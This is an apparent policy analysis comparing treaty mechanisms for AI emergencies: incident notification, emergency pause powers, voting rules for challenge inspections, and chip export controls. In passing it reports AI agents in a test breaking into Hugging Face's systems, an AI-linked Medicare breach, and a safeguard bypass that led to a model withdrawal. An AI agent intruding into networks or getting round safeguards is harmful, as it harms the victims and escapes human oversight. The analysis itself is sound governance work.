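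The International Health Regulations are the best model for setting a threshold. Officials answer four questions: whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread internationally, and whether it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify the WHO. States must also report every case of a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. An AI agreement could use a similar checklist and always require notification of certain events, such as the theft of a leading model's weights or entry into a nuclear command system. Officials could then issue a warning before they understood the cause.

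These deadlines all start after the incident. The 24-hour limit in the health regulations starts once the state has assessed the event, and the state has 48 hours to assess urgent reports. Under the code, the deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. If it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a five-day deadline from that date would have expired on 17 August, 24 days before the company emailed Australia. The deadline would not have shortened the weeks between the breach and its detection.

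Under the code, the report would also have gone to Brussels, but the AI Office would have had no duty to warn a foreign government. The nuclear convention requires states to warn each other but leaves each state to make its own power plants report. An AI agreement would need to require both companies to report to their governments and governments to warn each other. If the company had five days to report and the government had one more to pass on the warning, the victim might not be warned until the sixth day.

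The older treaties are also clearer about who handles warnings. Under the nuclear convention, each state names a contact point that is available at all times, and the IAEA keeps one too. The health regulations require something similar. However, the nuclear convention makes notification voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons, and governments would probably seek a comparable exception for military AI.

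States do not always meet the deadlines, so it helps if someone else can ask them for information. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff in China picked up a public statement about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The WHO asked China for information the next day. The regulations require a state to answer such a request within 24 hours, but China did not provide the information until 3 January. The WHO could still start the process without waiting for an official notification.

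### The right to demand an explanation

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues relies on a similar right. Under Article XI, a state that suspects another of breaking the agreement can ask it for clarification. The other state must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state can ask for a challenge inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a comparable procedure but allows ten days for the explanation. Halving that to five days makes sense for AI, though it may still be too long. If a prohibited training run took a month on 1,000 H100 chips, the explanation would be due well before the run ended. On 10,000 chips, the same run would end before the explanation was due, and on 100,000 chips it would end before the state had to acknowledge the question.

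The procedure is even less suited to AI agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached its source code in about 44 hours, so an acknowledgement sent at the 36-hour limit would have left only eight hours, and the explanation would not have been due for days. States have already accepted a shorter limit, at least on paper, in the health regulations, which require a reply within 24 hours. An AI agreement could require an acknowledgement within an hour or two and whatever facts are available within a day, and still allow five days for the full explanation.

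Article XI also depends on another state having grounds for suspicion, such as an unusual purchase of chips or a surge in a data centre's power use. It would not help a victim that did not know it had a problem, so an agreement would need a duty to notify as well.

### Objections

Governments may worry that a warning gives away secrets. After the September summit, Trump explained why he would rather not integrate American AI efforts with China's: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The same objection applies to warnings, because a report that an agent has broken into a well-defended network reveals something about how capable the model is.

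A first warning can give the victim the times, addresses and stolen passwords it needs without revealing the model's weights or training methods. Chan likewise suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The nuclear convention allows a state to supply information in confidence. Triolo expects the durability of the US–China channel to depend on how it protects sensitive information.

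The hardest case is probably one where an AI agent has found an unknown flaw in software that both countries use. The victim country needs to know about the flaw to fix it, but its intelligence services could use that knowledge to attack others. The warning government could first ask the software's maker to fix the flaw, but this would delay the warning.

A false alarm is a smaller problem, provided the recipient treats the first message as provisional. The US and Chinese militaries have used calls to correct a mistaken fear. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese officials were worried about a US attack. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming. He called again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol, and later told the Senate that the purpose was to reduce tension. The calls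 do not prove that a war was close, but they took little effort. A government warning others of an AI incident could say how confident it is and correct the message later. A long run of false alarms would still be harmful, which is another reason to keep routine notices away from senior officials.

Two incidents between the United States and China also support the worry that nobody will answer. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, immediately after shooting down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers. The line worked, but China refused the call. Its defence ministry said that the American action had not created the proper atmosphere for dialogue.

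A written AI warning requires less of the recipient than a call between ministers. The recipient can read it and protect its networks without appearing friendly, and has an obvious interest in doing so. In 2023, by contrast, the Pentagon wanted to explain something it had already done. The parties could also require the recipient to acknowledge a warning within a fixed time, and send regular test messages, as Washington and Moscow do on their own hotline. None of these measures would force an angry government to reply with technical facts. At the September summit, the two governments promised a separate agreement on military crisis communication, which suggests that both see room for improvement.

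The most difficult objection to answer is that sending a warning means admitting fault. A government that warns a rival admits that one of its own companies has broken into the rival's systems, and may expect demands for compensation or new sanctions. Nuclear states have faced a similar temptation to stay silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that appeared to come from the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no state sent a notification.

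Careful drafting would help a little. The parties could agree that a warning is not an admission of liability, allow a state to report that a model "may be involved", and treat late disclosure more harshly than the incident. But these terms only work if a government that stays silent has a real chance of being caught. Other countries can measure radioactive material that drifts over their borders, but an AI agent may leave traces only in the victim's computers and its developer's records, and the victim may overlook them, as Australia did in the Medicare case. Laws that make companies report to their own governments are therefore not enough. Potential victims also need monitoring that can detect intrusions, and employees need a safe way to disclose one that their company or government would prefer to hide.

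## Emergency powers that can be used before a vote

An emergency power lets one official or body act immediately, within limits that the members of an agreement set in advance, and the members review the action later. Lawyers call this delegation, and it makes sense when an emergency develops faster than a committee can decide. A training run on 10,000 H100 chips could pass the MIRI draft's limit in about three days, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were downloading its source code within 44 hours.

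The members must decide what event triggers the power, who holds it, what that person may order, how long the order lasts and who reviews it. They also need a default for what happens to the order if the reviewers cannot agree or never meet. Few existing rules are this complete. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully specifies when the system may run again.

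The table compares two powers in the MIRI draft with three that already exist in law.

| | MIRI emergency change | MIRI pause order | EU national measure | EU request on a model | WHO emergency declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Inaction poses a security risk | Monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour | A risky AI system breaks the rules and the company does not fix it | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | A serious health event that may spread between countries |
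| Who acts | Director-General | Coalition Technical Body | National market surveillance authority | European Commission | WHO Director-General |
| Measure | New compute thresholds, cluster sizes or research limits | Pause of one training run or a class of runs | Ban, restriction, withdrawal or recall in one country | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Declaration and non-binding recommendations |
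| Duration | 30 days | Until the body considers it safe to continue | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Three months for recommendations, no fixed limit for the declaration |
| Reviewer | Executive Council | Any Council member, by veto | Other member states and the Commission | EU courts, at least over a fine | Expert committee, which only advises |
| Default | The change lapses | The pause continues | The measure stands | The request stands | Recommendations lapse, the declaration continues |

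### The MIRI draft's 30-day power

Under Article III of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General may immediately change the compute thresholds for training, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The only condition is that inaction would pose a security risk. A change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

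The condition is very broad. The draft doesn't define a security risk, set a standard of evidence, or require the Director-General to publish reasons. It also doesn't limit the power to making rules stricter, so on paper a Director-General could raise a threshold overnight, for instance because a state outside the agreement was about to overtake the members. The power does not extend to the agreement's purposes or governance structure, which only the Council can amend.

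In a hypothetical case, researchers publish a method that lets developers reach a given level of ability with about a third of the computation. On day 0, the Director-General lowers the limit on training runs from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. China supports the cut, but the United States objects because an American company is 12 days into a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP that both countries' inspectors approved. The company is using 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization, so the whole run takes about 23 days and has already used about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than the new limit.

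The new limit applies immediately. Article IV requires a member that discovers a run above the limit to report and halt it, even if the run began legally. The US government would therefore probably have to stop the company, though the company's lawyers could argue that the inspectors' approval still protects the run.

It is unclear whether the United States could end the cut before day 30. Article III gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and sets no date from which the veto applies. Scher and colleagues comment that the body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed", which suggests that an American veto on day 1 would restore the old limit that day. But under the paragraph on emergency changes, the changes "remain in effect for thirty days", and the veto is mentioned only in relation to what happens afterward. Lawyers usually give a specific rule like this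 priority over a general one, so the 30 days may be guaranteed.

If a veto takes effect immediately, either the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based, can end the use of the emergency power at once. If it takes effect only from day 30, the American company loses a month to a mistaken cut. A guaranteed period seems better, since an emergency power is not much use if the affected state can cancel it the next day. Negotiators could settle when the veto takes effect with one sentence in the agreement.

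On day 30, the limit returns to 10^24 FLOP because the Council needs consensus to keep the cut and the United States still objects. The company has about 11 days of training left, but it might still have to wait, because a run that a member has halted for exceeding the limit may resume only with the technical body's approval. The draft has no rule to prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same cut on day 31, which would make the 30-day limit meaningless.

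China would keep some control after the cut expires on day 30, because its inspectors could still refuse approval for each new run above 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The expiry matters more for runs already under way and for rules on clusters and research, where no such approval applies.

Thirty days is also too short for changes to cluster size. Scher and colleagues think the threshold for monitoring might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. If the Director-General made this change in an emergency, the owner of 12 H100s would have to move them into a monitored facility. The draft allows 120 days for such moves when the agreement first takes effect and normally requires 14 days' notice before anyone transfers chips, so the emergency change could expire before most owners had complied.

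### Orders to pause training or power off chips

Under Article IV, the technical body can pause a training run, or a class of runs, if monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the body considers it safe to continue. Because the order has no 30-day limit, the technical body could pause every run above 3 × 10^23 FLOP indefinitely, with much the same effect as the threshold cut. A Council member could still veto the order. Leaving the pause open-ended is defensible, since a danger that inspectors find in a model does not disappear after a month, but it gives the technical body a way around the limit on emergency changes.

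The pause order would not cover every emergency. It is part of the rules on training runs that developers must declare, so it probably does not cover runs below 10^22 FLOP. It also applies to training, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If a finished model caused the emergency, the technical body would need a different power.

The closest power is in Article VII. If the technical body concludes that it cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner must power them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. This is drastic, because the chips in a large data centre may be serving millions of customers with permitted models. The trigger is a failure of monitoring, whether or not a model is dangerous, so it would be a stretch to use this power against a misbehaving agent in a data centre that inspectors can monitor.

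### Emergency plans and safety tests in other drafts

Miotti's treaty text requires each state to develop at least one plan for swiftly detecting and halting dangerous AI, but it gives no international official emergency powers. Examples include stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the moratorium threshold, and withdrawing access to a model's API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model on the developer's computers. States must test their plans "at regular intervals", but the text does not fix the interval or require states to share the results. Nobody could lower the threshold in an emergency, because the states review it at meetings required only once a year.

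The drills are still worth copying, because a legal power to halt an AI system is useless if nobody can carry out the order. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that roughly 80% had no stop. Incidents involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop the system, while those involving informational, economic or societal harm mostly lacked the legal or institutional means. Two language models coded the incidents, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution, but OpenAI's experience in July is consistent with the finding. The company had full authority over its own test but took five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping it.

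A useful drill would halt a real training run at a time the staff did not expect. It would also check that someone had secured the saved copies of the model's weights. A state could choose an unimportant run to keep the cost down.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a framework of technology and regulation for preventing training runs above a critical compute threshold. Despite its name, it is closer to a standing limit than an emergency power.

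*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which evaluations of a model could lead to a pause in its development. AI safety institutes would evaluate models above a compute threshold periodically during development, with some access to the models' inner workings. The developer would have to convince the institutes that its model does not pose an unacceptable risk from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. If the institutes determined that the risk was unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused.

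Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps in an emergency, because officials do not have to prove that a disaster is imminent. However, Scholefield and colleagues set no deadline for states to act, no maximum length for the pause and no later review. They also do not explain what happens if the American institute clears a model that the British one considers dangerous. They expect the institutes to recognise each other's results, since an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. A pause of an American model could therefore depend on the American institute.

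The test results may also be hard to interpret. The UK's institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that does well on a test of dangerous abilities is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer questions about biology without being able to help a non-expert make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that clearly justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help. Such a trial would provide much stronger evidence but would probably take weeks or months, so it suits release decisions better than emergencies.

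### The EU's powers to restrict or recall AI

The EU AI Act divides these powers between national authorities and the European Commission. National authorities deal mainly with AI systems, meaning finished products such as recruitment software, while the Commission deals with the general-purpose models that many of those products run on.

Each country has market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are safe. If an authority has good reason to think that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the system. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or restrict the system on its national market, or withdraw or recall it. An authority can also order a company to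 deal with the risk from a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states of a national ban or restriction. They then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits, such as social scoring. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must restrict the system too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification, or within 60 days for a prohibited practice. A country must withdraw its measure if the Commission finds it unjustified.

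If other governments do nothing, an EU measure stays in force, but a threshold change under the MIRI draft expires. The EU default lets a country protect its own population without first persuading anyone else. It is less suitable for a rule that binds every member from the first day, because one official's mistake would stay in force everywhere until governments agreed to correct it.

The Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". It may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and can make the developer's commitments binding. To request that a developer reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern. The Act does not attach this condition to a recall, so on its face the Commission can request a recall, the harshest measure,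 on weaker grounds than it needs to request risk reduction.

The Commission cannot remove a model by itself, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that ignores its request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would not affect a model that a company is still testing internally, as OpenAI was in July.

No national ban or Commission recall under these provisions is publicly known as of December 2026. This is unsurprising because the powers have applied for only four months. Even if a country had notified a ban on the first day, the ordinary objection period would have run until early November.

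Italy has acted much faster under data protection law. On 30 March 2023, the president of its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. He acted alone, under a rule that cancels an urgent order unless the authority's board ratifies it at its next meeting, within 30 days. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after improving its privacy notices and controls. This procedure is close to the MIRI draft's, in which one official acts first and colleagues decide within a month, but the Italian board did not need a rival government's consent.

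### Declaring a health emergency

The Director-General of the World Health Organization can declare a public health emergency of international concern without a vote of the member states. The International Health Regulations require the Director-General to consult the country where the event is happening and a committee of experts, but the Director-General alone makes the final decision.

For COVID-19, declaring an emergency took 30 days from the first alert on 31 December 2019. The expert committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the WHO Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. The committee recommended a declaration when it met again on 30 January, and Tedros made one the same day. By then the virus had reached 18 countries outside China. He ended the emergency on 5 May 2023.

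WHO Director-General Tedros could declare an emergency without the experts' agreement. He did so over mpox in July 2022, although most of the committee's members had opposed it. In January 2020, however, he delayed a decision on COVID-19 because he wanted more support.

A WHO emergency declaration also has much weaker effects than a threshold change under the MIRI draft. It allows the WHO's Director-General to issue temporary recommendations on matters such as screening and travel, but governments may ignore them. Many did in early 2020, when they restricted travel against the WHO's advice. By changing a threshold, the head of the AI body could make a training run illegal overnight, so member states would probably demand stronger evidence and closer review. An AI agreement could let the head of the body declare an emergency within hours on limited evidence, to alert governments and companies,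 but require firmer evidence for a binding order.

### Abuse and permanence

Governments may fear that an official will use an emergency power for political reasons or without good reason. A US order to Anthropic shows how this suspicion can arise, even though no international body was involved. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

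According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. It did not publish the order or state its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

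Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order, once Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method. Ending a restriction once a specific fault is fixed is sensible, and an AI agreement could do the same. But the public could not judge whether the restriction was necessary, and a foreign government would have had even less reason to trust that it was. An international body would need to publish at least a summary of its evidence, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

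An expiry date can help keep an emergency from becoming permanent, but it is a weak check when the person who holds the emergency powers can also extend them. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

Independent review does not guarantee that an emergency measure will end, either. The WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months, yet the polio emergency it declared in May 2014 was still in place more than eleven years later, after regular expert reviews. Polio was still spreading, so the extensions are not evidence of abuse, but they do suggest that reviewers tend to extend a measure for as long as the original danger exists. The danger from a more efficient training method could last indefinitely.

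The MIRI draft is stricter, because the Director-General needs the Council's approval to keep an emergency change beyond 30 days. The safeguard would be more reliable if the Director-General could not reissue an expired change without new evidence, and if pause orders also came up for review on a fixed date. The drawback is that a good change can also expire. If a new method makes the old threshold unsafe, it will still be unsafe after 30 days, and one Council member's objection is enough to restore it. Mistakenly lowering the threshold for 30 days does less damage. It would delay a developer by about a month, which is a real setback but small compared with the seven months by which Finke thinks American models lead China's.

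Officials may also use their powers too little. The MIRI draft's Director-General serves a four-year term and needs the consent of both the United States and China for a second, so he or she has good reason not to anger either government over uncertain evidence. Even a power that anyone can use may go unused. Perez describes a man who got caught in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later.

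Making some triggers mandatory would reduce this problem. For example, the agreement could require the Director-General to order a halt within an hour if inspectors found an undeclared training run above the limit. Neither Washington nor Beijing could then easily accuse the Director-General of taking sides, and the Council could still review the order afterward.

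## How unanimity rules slow or block a response

Many international bodies can act only if every member agrees, so any government can block an emergency response, including the government whose data centre caused the alarm. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could refuse a short-notice inspection of a site on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, but states have been reluctant to use the procedure.

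### What silence and a single objection do

Under a strict unanimity rule, every member has to vote in favour, so a member that doesn't reply blocks the proposal. Under a consensus rule, a proposal passes if nobody objects, so a government with mild doubts can let it through by staying silent. A majority rule requires more than half of the votes. Under a reverse voting rule, the measure goes ahead unless a stated majority votes to stop it.

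| Rule | One member objects | One member does not reply | Nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Measure fails | Measure fails | Measure fails |
| Consensus | Measure fails | Measure passes | Measure passes, if someone has formally proposed it |
| Majority | Measure passes if more than half support it | Depends on whether the rule counts all members or only those voting | Measure fails |
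| Reverse vote | Measure goes ahead | Measure goes ahead | Measure goes ahead |

Unanimity usually means that every government must approve a measure, while consensus usually means that none objects. The difference matters when an alert arrives at night and some governments may be slow to reply. NATO often circulates a proposal with a deadline and adopts it if no ally objects in time. An AI agreement could do the same with a deadline of a few hours. The MIRI draft requires consensus but sets no deadline and has no rule on whether silence counts as agreement. A government could therefore block a measure without objecting, by asking for more information until the emergency had passed.

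### The chance that everyone agrees

In a simple model, unanimous agreement quickly becomes unlikely as a council grows. If each of its *n* members independently agrees to a proposal with probability *p*, the probability that all of them agree is *p*^*n*.

| Members | *p* = 0.80 | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| 15 | 4% | 46% | 86% |
| 42 | Under 0.01% | 12% | 66% |

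The last row has 42 members, the same number as the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls. Two states that are each 95% likely to agree will both agree about 90% of the time. For 42 states to agree that often, each would have to be about 99.8% likely to agree. A majority rule is much less sensitive to size. If each of 15 members is 80% likely to support a proposal, at least eight will support it more than 99% of the time.

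But governments don't decide independently. Allies tend to vote together, and a government that wouldn't object alone may object once another has. Members also bargain, so one that refuses at first may agree after the wording changes. If all 42 members always followed the same leader, they would agree whenever the leader did, which is 95% of the time. The 12% figure is therefore best read as a warning that large bodies may struggle to agree, not as a forecast for any particular one.

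The more serious flaw is that the model uses the same *p* for every member, although a government is far less likely to agree to a measure against itself. Suppose a government would accept an inspection of its own suspected site 10% of the time, while the other member of a two-member council still agrees 95% of the time. The chance of consensus falls from 90% to 9.5%. A two-member council therefore acts quickly when both members are worried about someone else, but may be unable to act at all when one of them is the suspect.

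### Challenge inspections in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would already be present at the monitored data centres that are allowed, so a challenge inspection is mainly for an undeclared site, such as a warehouse that draws an unusual amount of power. Article X allows any member to request one based on credible information. The Executive Council can then ask for more information, propose an inspection or decide to do nothing.

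An inspection needs the Council's approval by consensus. The state where the site is must then let inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the inspected and the requesting state must approve the inspectors, although the technical body would keep lists of people approved in advance. A state would not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council agreed to change the limit.

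Inspectors who arrive within 24 hours could interrupt many prohibited training runs before they pass the draft's limit. A run on 10,000 H100 chips would take about three days to pass it, but a run on 100,000 chips could take seven hours, so inspectors might arrive too late. The 24 hours begin only when the Council calls for the inspection, and the draft does not limit how long the Council may take to call for it.

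Suppose American intelligence finds signs of a secret data centre in western China. The United States asks for an inspection, and China objects. The draft does not exclude a suspected country from the decision, so the inspection does not happen. The United States could ask the Council to rule that China had broken the agreement, but the draft requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions. If such a ruling counts as proactive, China could block it as well. China would have the same problem if it suspected a site in Nevada.

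The other government could still learn something from a refusal, because a guilty state has a stronger reason to refuse an inspection than an innocent one, which might welcome the chance to clear its name. But an innocent state may also refuse, for instance to protect a military laboratory, so the United States could not treat a veto as proof of guilt. The rule would also tend to permit the inspections least likely to find anything.

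Even without an inspection, the draft lets the two governments run their own verification with satellites and other intelligence, and it requires the technical body to give them everything it learns. It also allows a state to use force against a serious threat as a last resort. A veto on inspections is dangerous partly because it removes a peaceful way to settle a suspicion while leaving the more drastic options in place.

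The veto could also protect states outside the Council. China, for example, could veto an inspection of a suspected site in a friendly country for diplomatic reasons. Adding Russia, Britain and France to the Council would make it more representative but would add three more vetoes and three more groups of allies to protect.

Majority voting would prevent most of the delays and blocked decisions that unanimity rules allow. Article III of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty, the related draft with a 15-member council, lets a majority approve a challenge inspection. The council would seek consensus on matters of substance for 24 hours and then vote, so a suspected country could delay a decision for a day but would need allies to defeat it. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no vetoes. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept this,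 since other governments could then force inspections of its most sensitive laboratories.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention reverses the vote

However, states have accepted an even stronger rule for chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected one may take part in the decision.

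The convention's Council has 41 members, and stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both states in the dispute have seats, only the other 39 members can vote, so the inspection goes ahead if nine of them are absent. Preparations begin while the Council considers the request, and under the convention its discussions must not delay the inspection.

| | MIRI draft | *If Anyone Builds It* treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
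|---|---|---|---|
| Council members | 2 at first | 15 | 41 |
| Vote | Consensus to approve | Majority to approve | Three quarters to stop |
| Suspect's power | Can block the inspection | One vote, if it has a seat | No vote |
| Time for a decision | No limit | Consensus sought for 24 hours, then a vote | 12 hours |
| If nobody votes | No inspection | No inspection | Inspection goes ahead |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is slower after the vote. Under its *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach its border. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. The two sides may then spend up to 72 hours negotiating the site's boundary. The state must let inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival, which is five days after the shortest permitted notice. For most sites that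 a state has already declared, inspectors get access much sooner, within about 27 hours of arrival.

Five days would be too long to wait for access to a training run on 10,000 chips. An AI agreement would do better to combine the convention's vote with the MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline for access.

It would also need different rules inside the building. The convention allows an inspected state to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computer systems. In a data centre, inspectors need to examine the computers, and logging them off could hide a training run. The convention also exempts people leaving the site from searches, but a person could carry a model's weights out on a small drive. The MIRI draft allows searches of people as well as vehicles. Neither rule would stop someone sending the weights out over a network, so inspectors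 would need to secure the connections first.

The reverse vote has had no real test. In July 2025, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, reported that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997 (*Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). States have had reasons to request one. For example, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considers a request after an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018 that killed about 43 people.

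Governments have preferred less confrontational methods. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and elsewhere under other arrangements. According to War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, the organisation habitually decides by consensus and is reluctant to appear too coercive. A government may also fear that requesting an inspection will expose its intelligence sources, or that the accused will demand one in return. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because someone has moved the evidence, the accused can claim to have been cleared.

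An unused power may become harder to use. Masterson (2021), in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, suggests that the lack of any precedent may have led the Syrian government to think it could keep and use some chemical weapons without much risk. This is plausible but hard to prove, because Syria had many other reasons to expect little punishment. Masterson also reports that by early 2021 Syria had not let inspectors into two sites that the Council had told it to open in July 2020. Even under a good voting rule, a government can still refuse to let inspectors in.

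Missing information can also delay inspectors. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not told the OPCW which border crossings or airports inspectors should use, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies. Ten percent had given no usable information about visas. A state that has 24 hours to admit a team cannot spend two days on its visas, so an AI agreement should require this information before it takes effect and penalise states that don't provide it.

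The convention's rule also works differently when a council has only two members. If the United States requests an inspection in China, both are parties to the dispute and neither may vote, so nobody can stop the inspection and it goes ahead. Each government would in effect have a right to inspect the other. This has a precedent in New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, which allowed each side 18 inspections a year without a vote. The MIRI draft's limit of 20 could serve as a similar quota.

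American and Chinese companies would each worry that the other country might use inspections to learn their training methods. A quota on inspections limits how often this can happen. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets its Council consider charging a state for an abusive request, but an inspection would cost far less than a leading developer's secrets are worth. Inspectors from third countries would probably reassure companies more. The convention excludes nationals of both states in the dispute from the inspection team, but an AI body that did the same would lose many of the people best able to recognise a prohibited training run.

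### The deadlock over chip exports

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the closest real example of a veto over AI hardware. Its members must all agree before adding a new technology to the common control list. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* reports that members hold only one plenary meeting a year and that adding a technology can take up to three years. If the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it would fall by a factor of 27 over three years.

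The process became even harder after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Other members were trying to keep advanced chips out of Russian weapons, but Russia could block additions to the common list. They could not expel Russia because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure, and CSIS says any expulsion would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia.

Other members began to adopt the blocked controls at home. In 2024, France, Britain, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan and others introduced or expanded national rules on advanced semiconductors, quantum computers or the machines that make chips. That September, the US Commerce Department created an exception that let exporters send certain items to countries with equivalent controls without a separate licence. CSIS counts 11 countries that had adopted or announced similar rules. It counts 24 technologies under the US exception,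 although not every country qualified for all of them.

This works without a vote because each government controls its own exports. A country that declines to join loses the easier access but cannot stop the others. The common list also remained useful. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes that Western governments based their trade restrictions against Russia partly on the existing regimes' lists.

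The European Union moved more slowly. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reports that in May 2024 the EU's trade chief, Valdis Dombrovskis, welcomed a commitment by EU ministers to work on putting controls into EU law when Russia blocks their formal adoption. On 8 September 2025, more than three and a half years after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Commission added to the EU control list items that Russia had blocked, including advanced computing circuits and equipment for making and testing chips. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) notes that the European Parliament then had two months to object.

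National rules also leave gaps. Goods move freely inside the EU, so a company can buy an item in a member state that restricts its export, ship it to one that doesn't, and export it from there. The Commission calls this "forum shopping". CSIS quotes Norway's view that effective control depends on as many countries as possible having the same rules. A coalition that acts without consensus can act sooner, but some chips will still be exported through countries outside it.

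An AI agreement could copy this approach for chip sales, since willing states could tighten their own controls while a larger body argued. The approach would not help with inspections, because France can ban chip exports by law but cannot give its inspectors the right to enter a data centre in another country.

### How UN sanctions on Iran returned despite two vetoes

In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and lifted its own sanctions. Western governments knew that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China could veto restoring them. The negotiators therefore agreed on a "snapback" procedure, under which a complaint of a serious breach by a party to the deal would bring the sanctions back unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

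According to UN News (2025), if a participant in the deal notifies the Council of a significant breach, the Council has to vote within 30 days on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If that resolution fails, the old sanctions return automatically. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Britain, France or the United States could bring back the sanctions by vetoing the relief. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop this.

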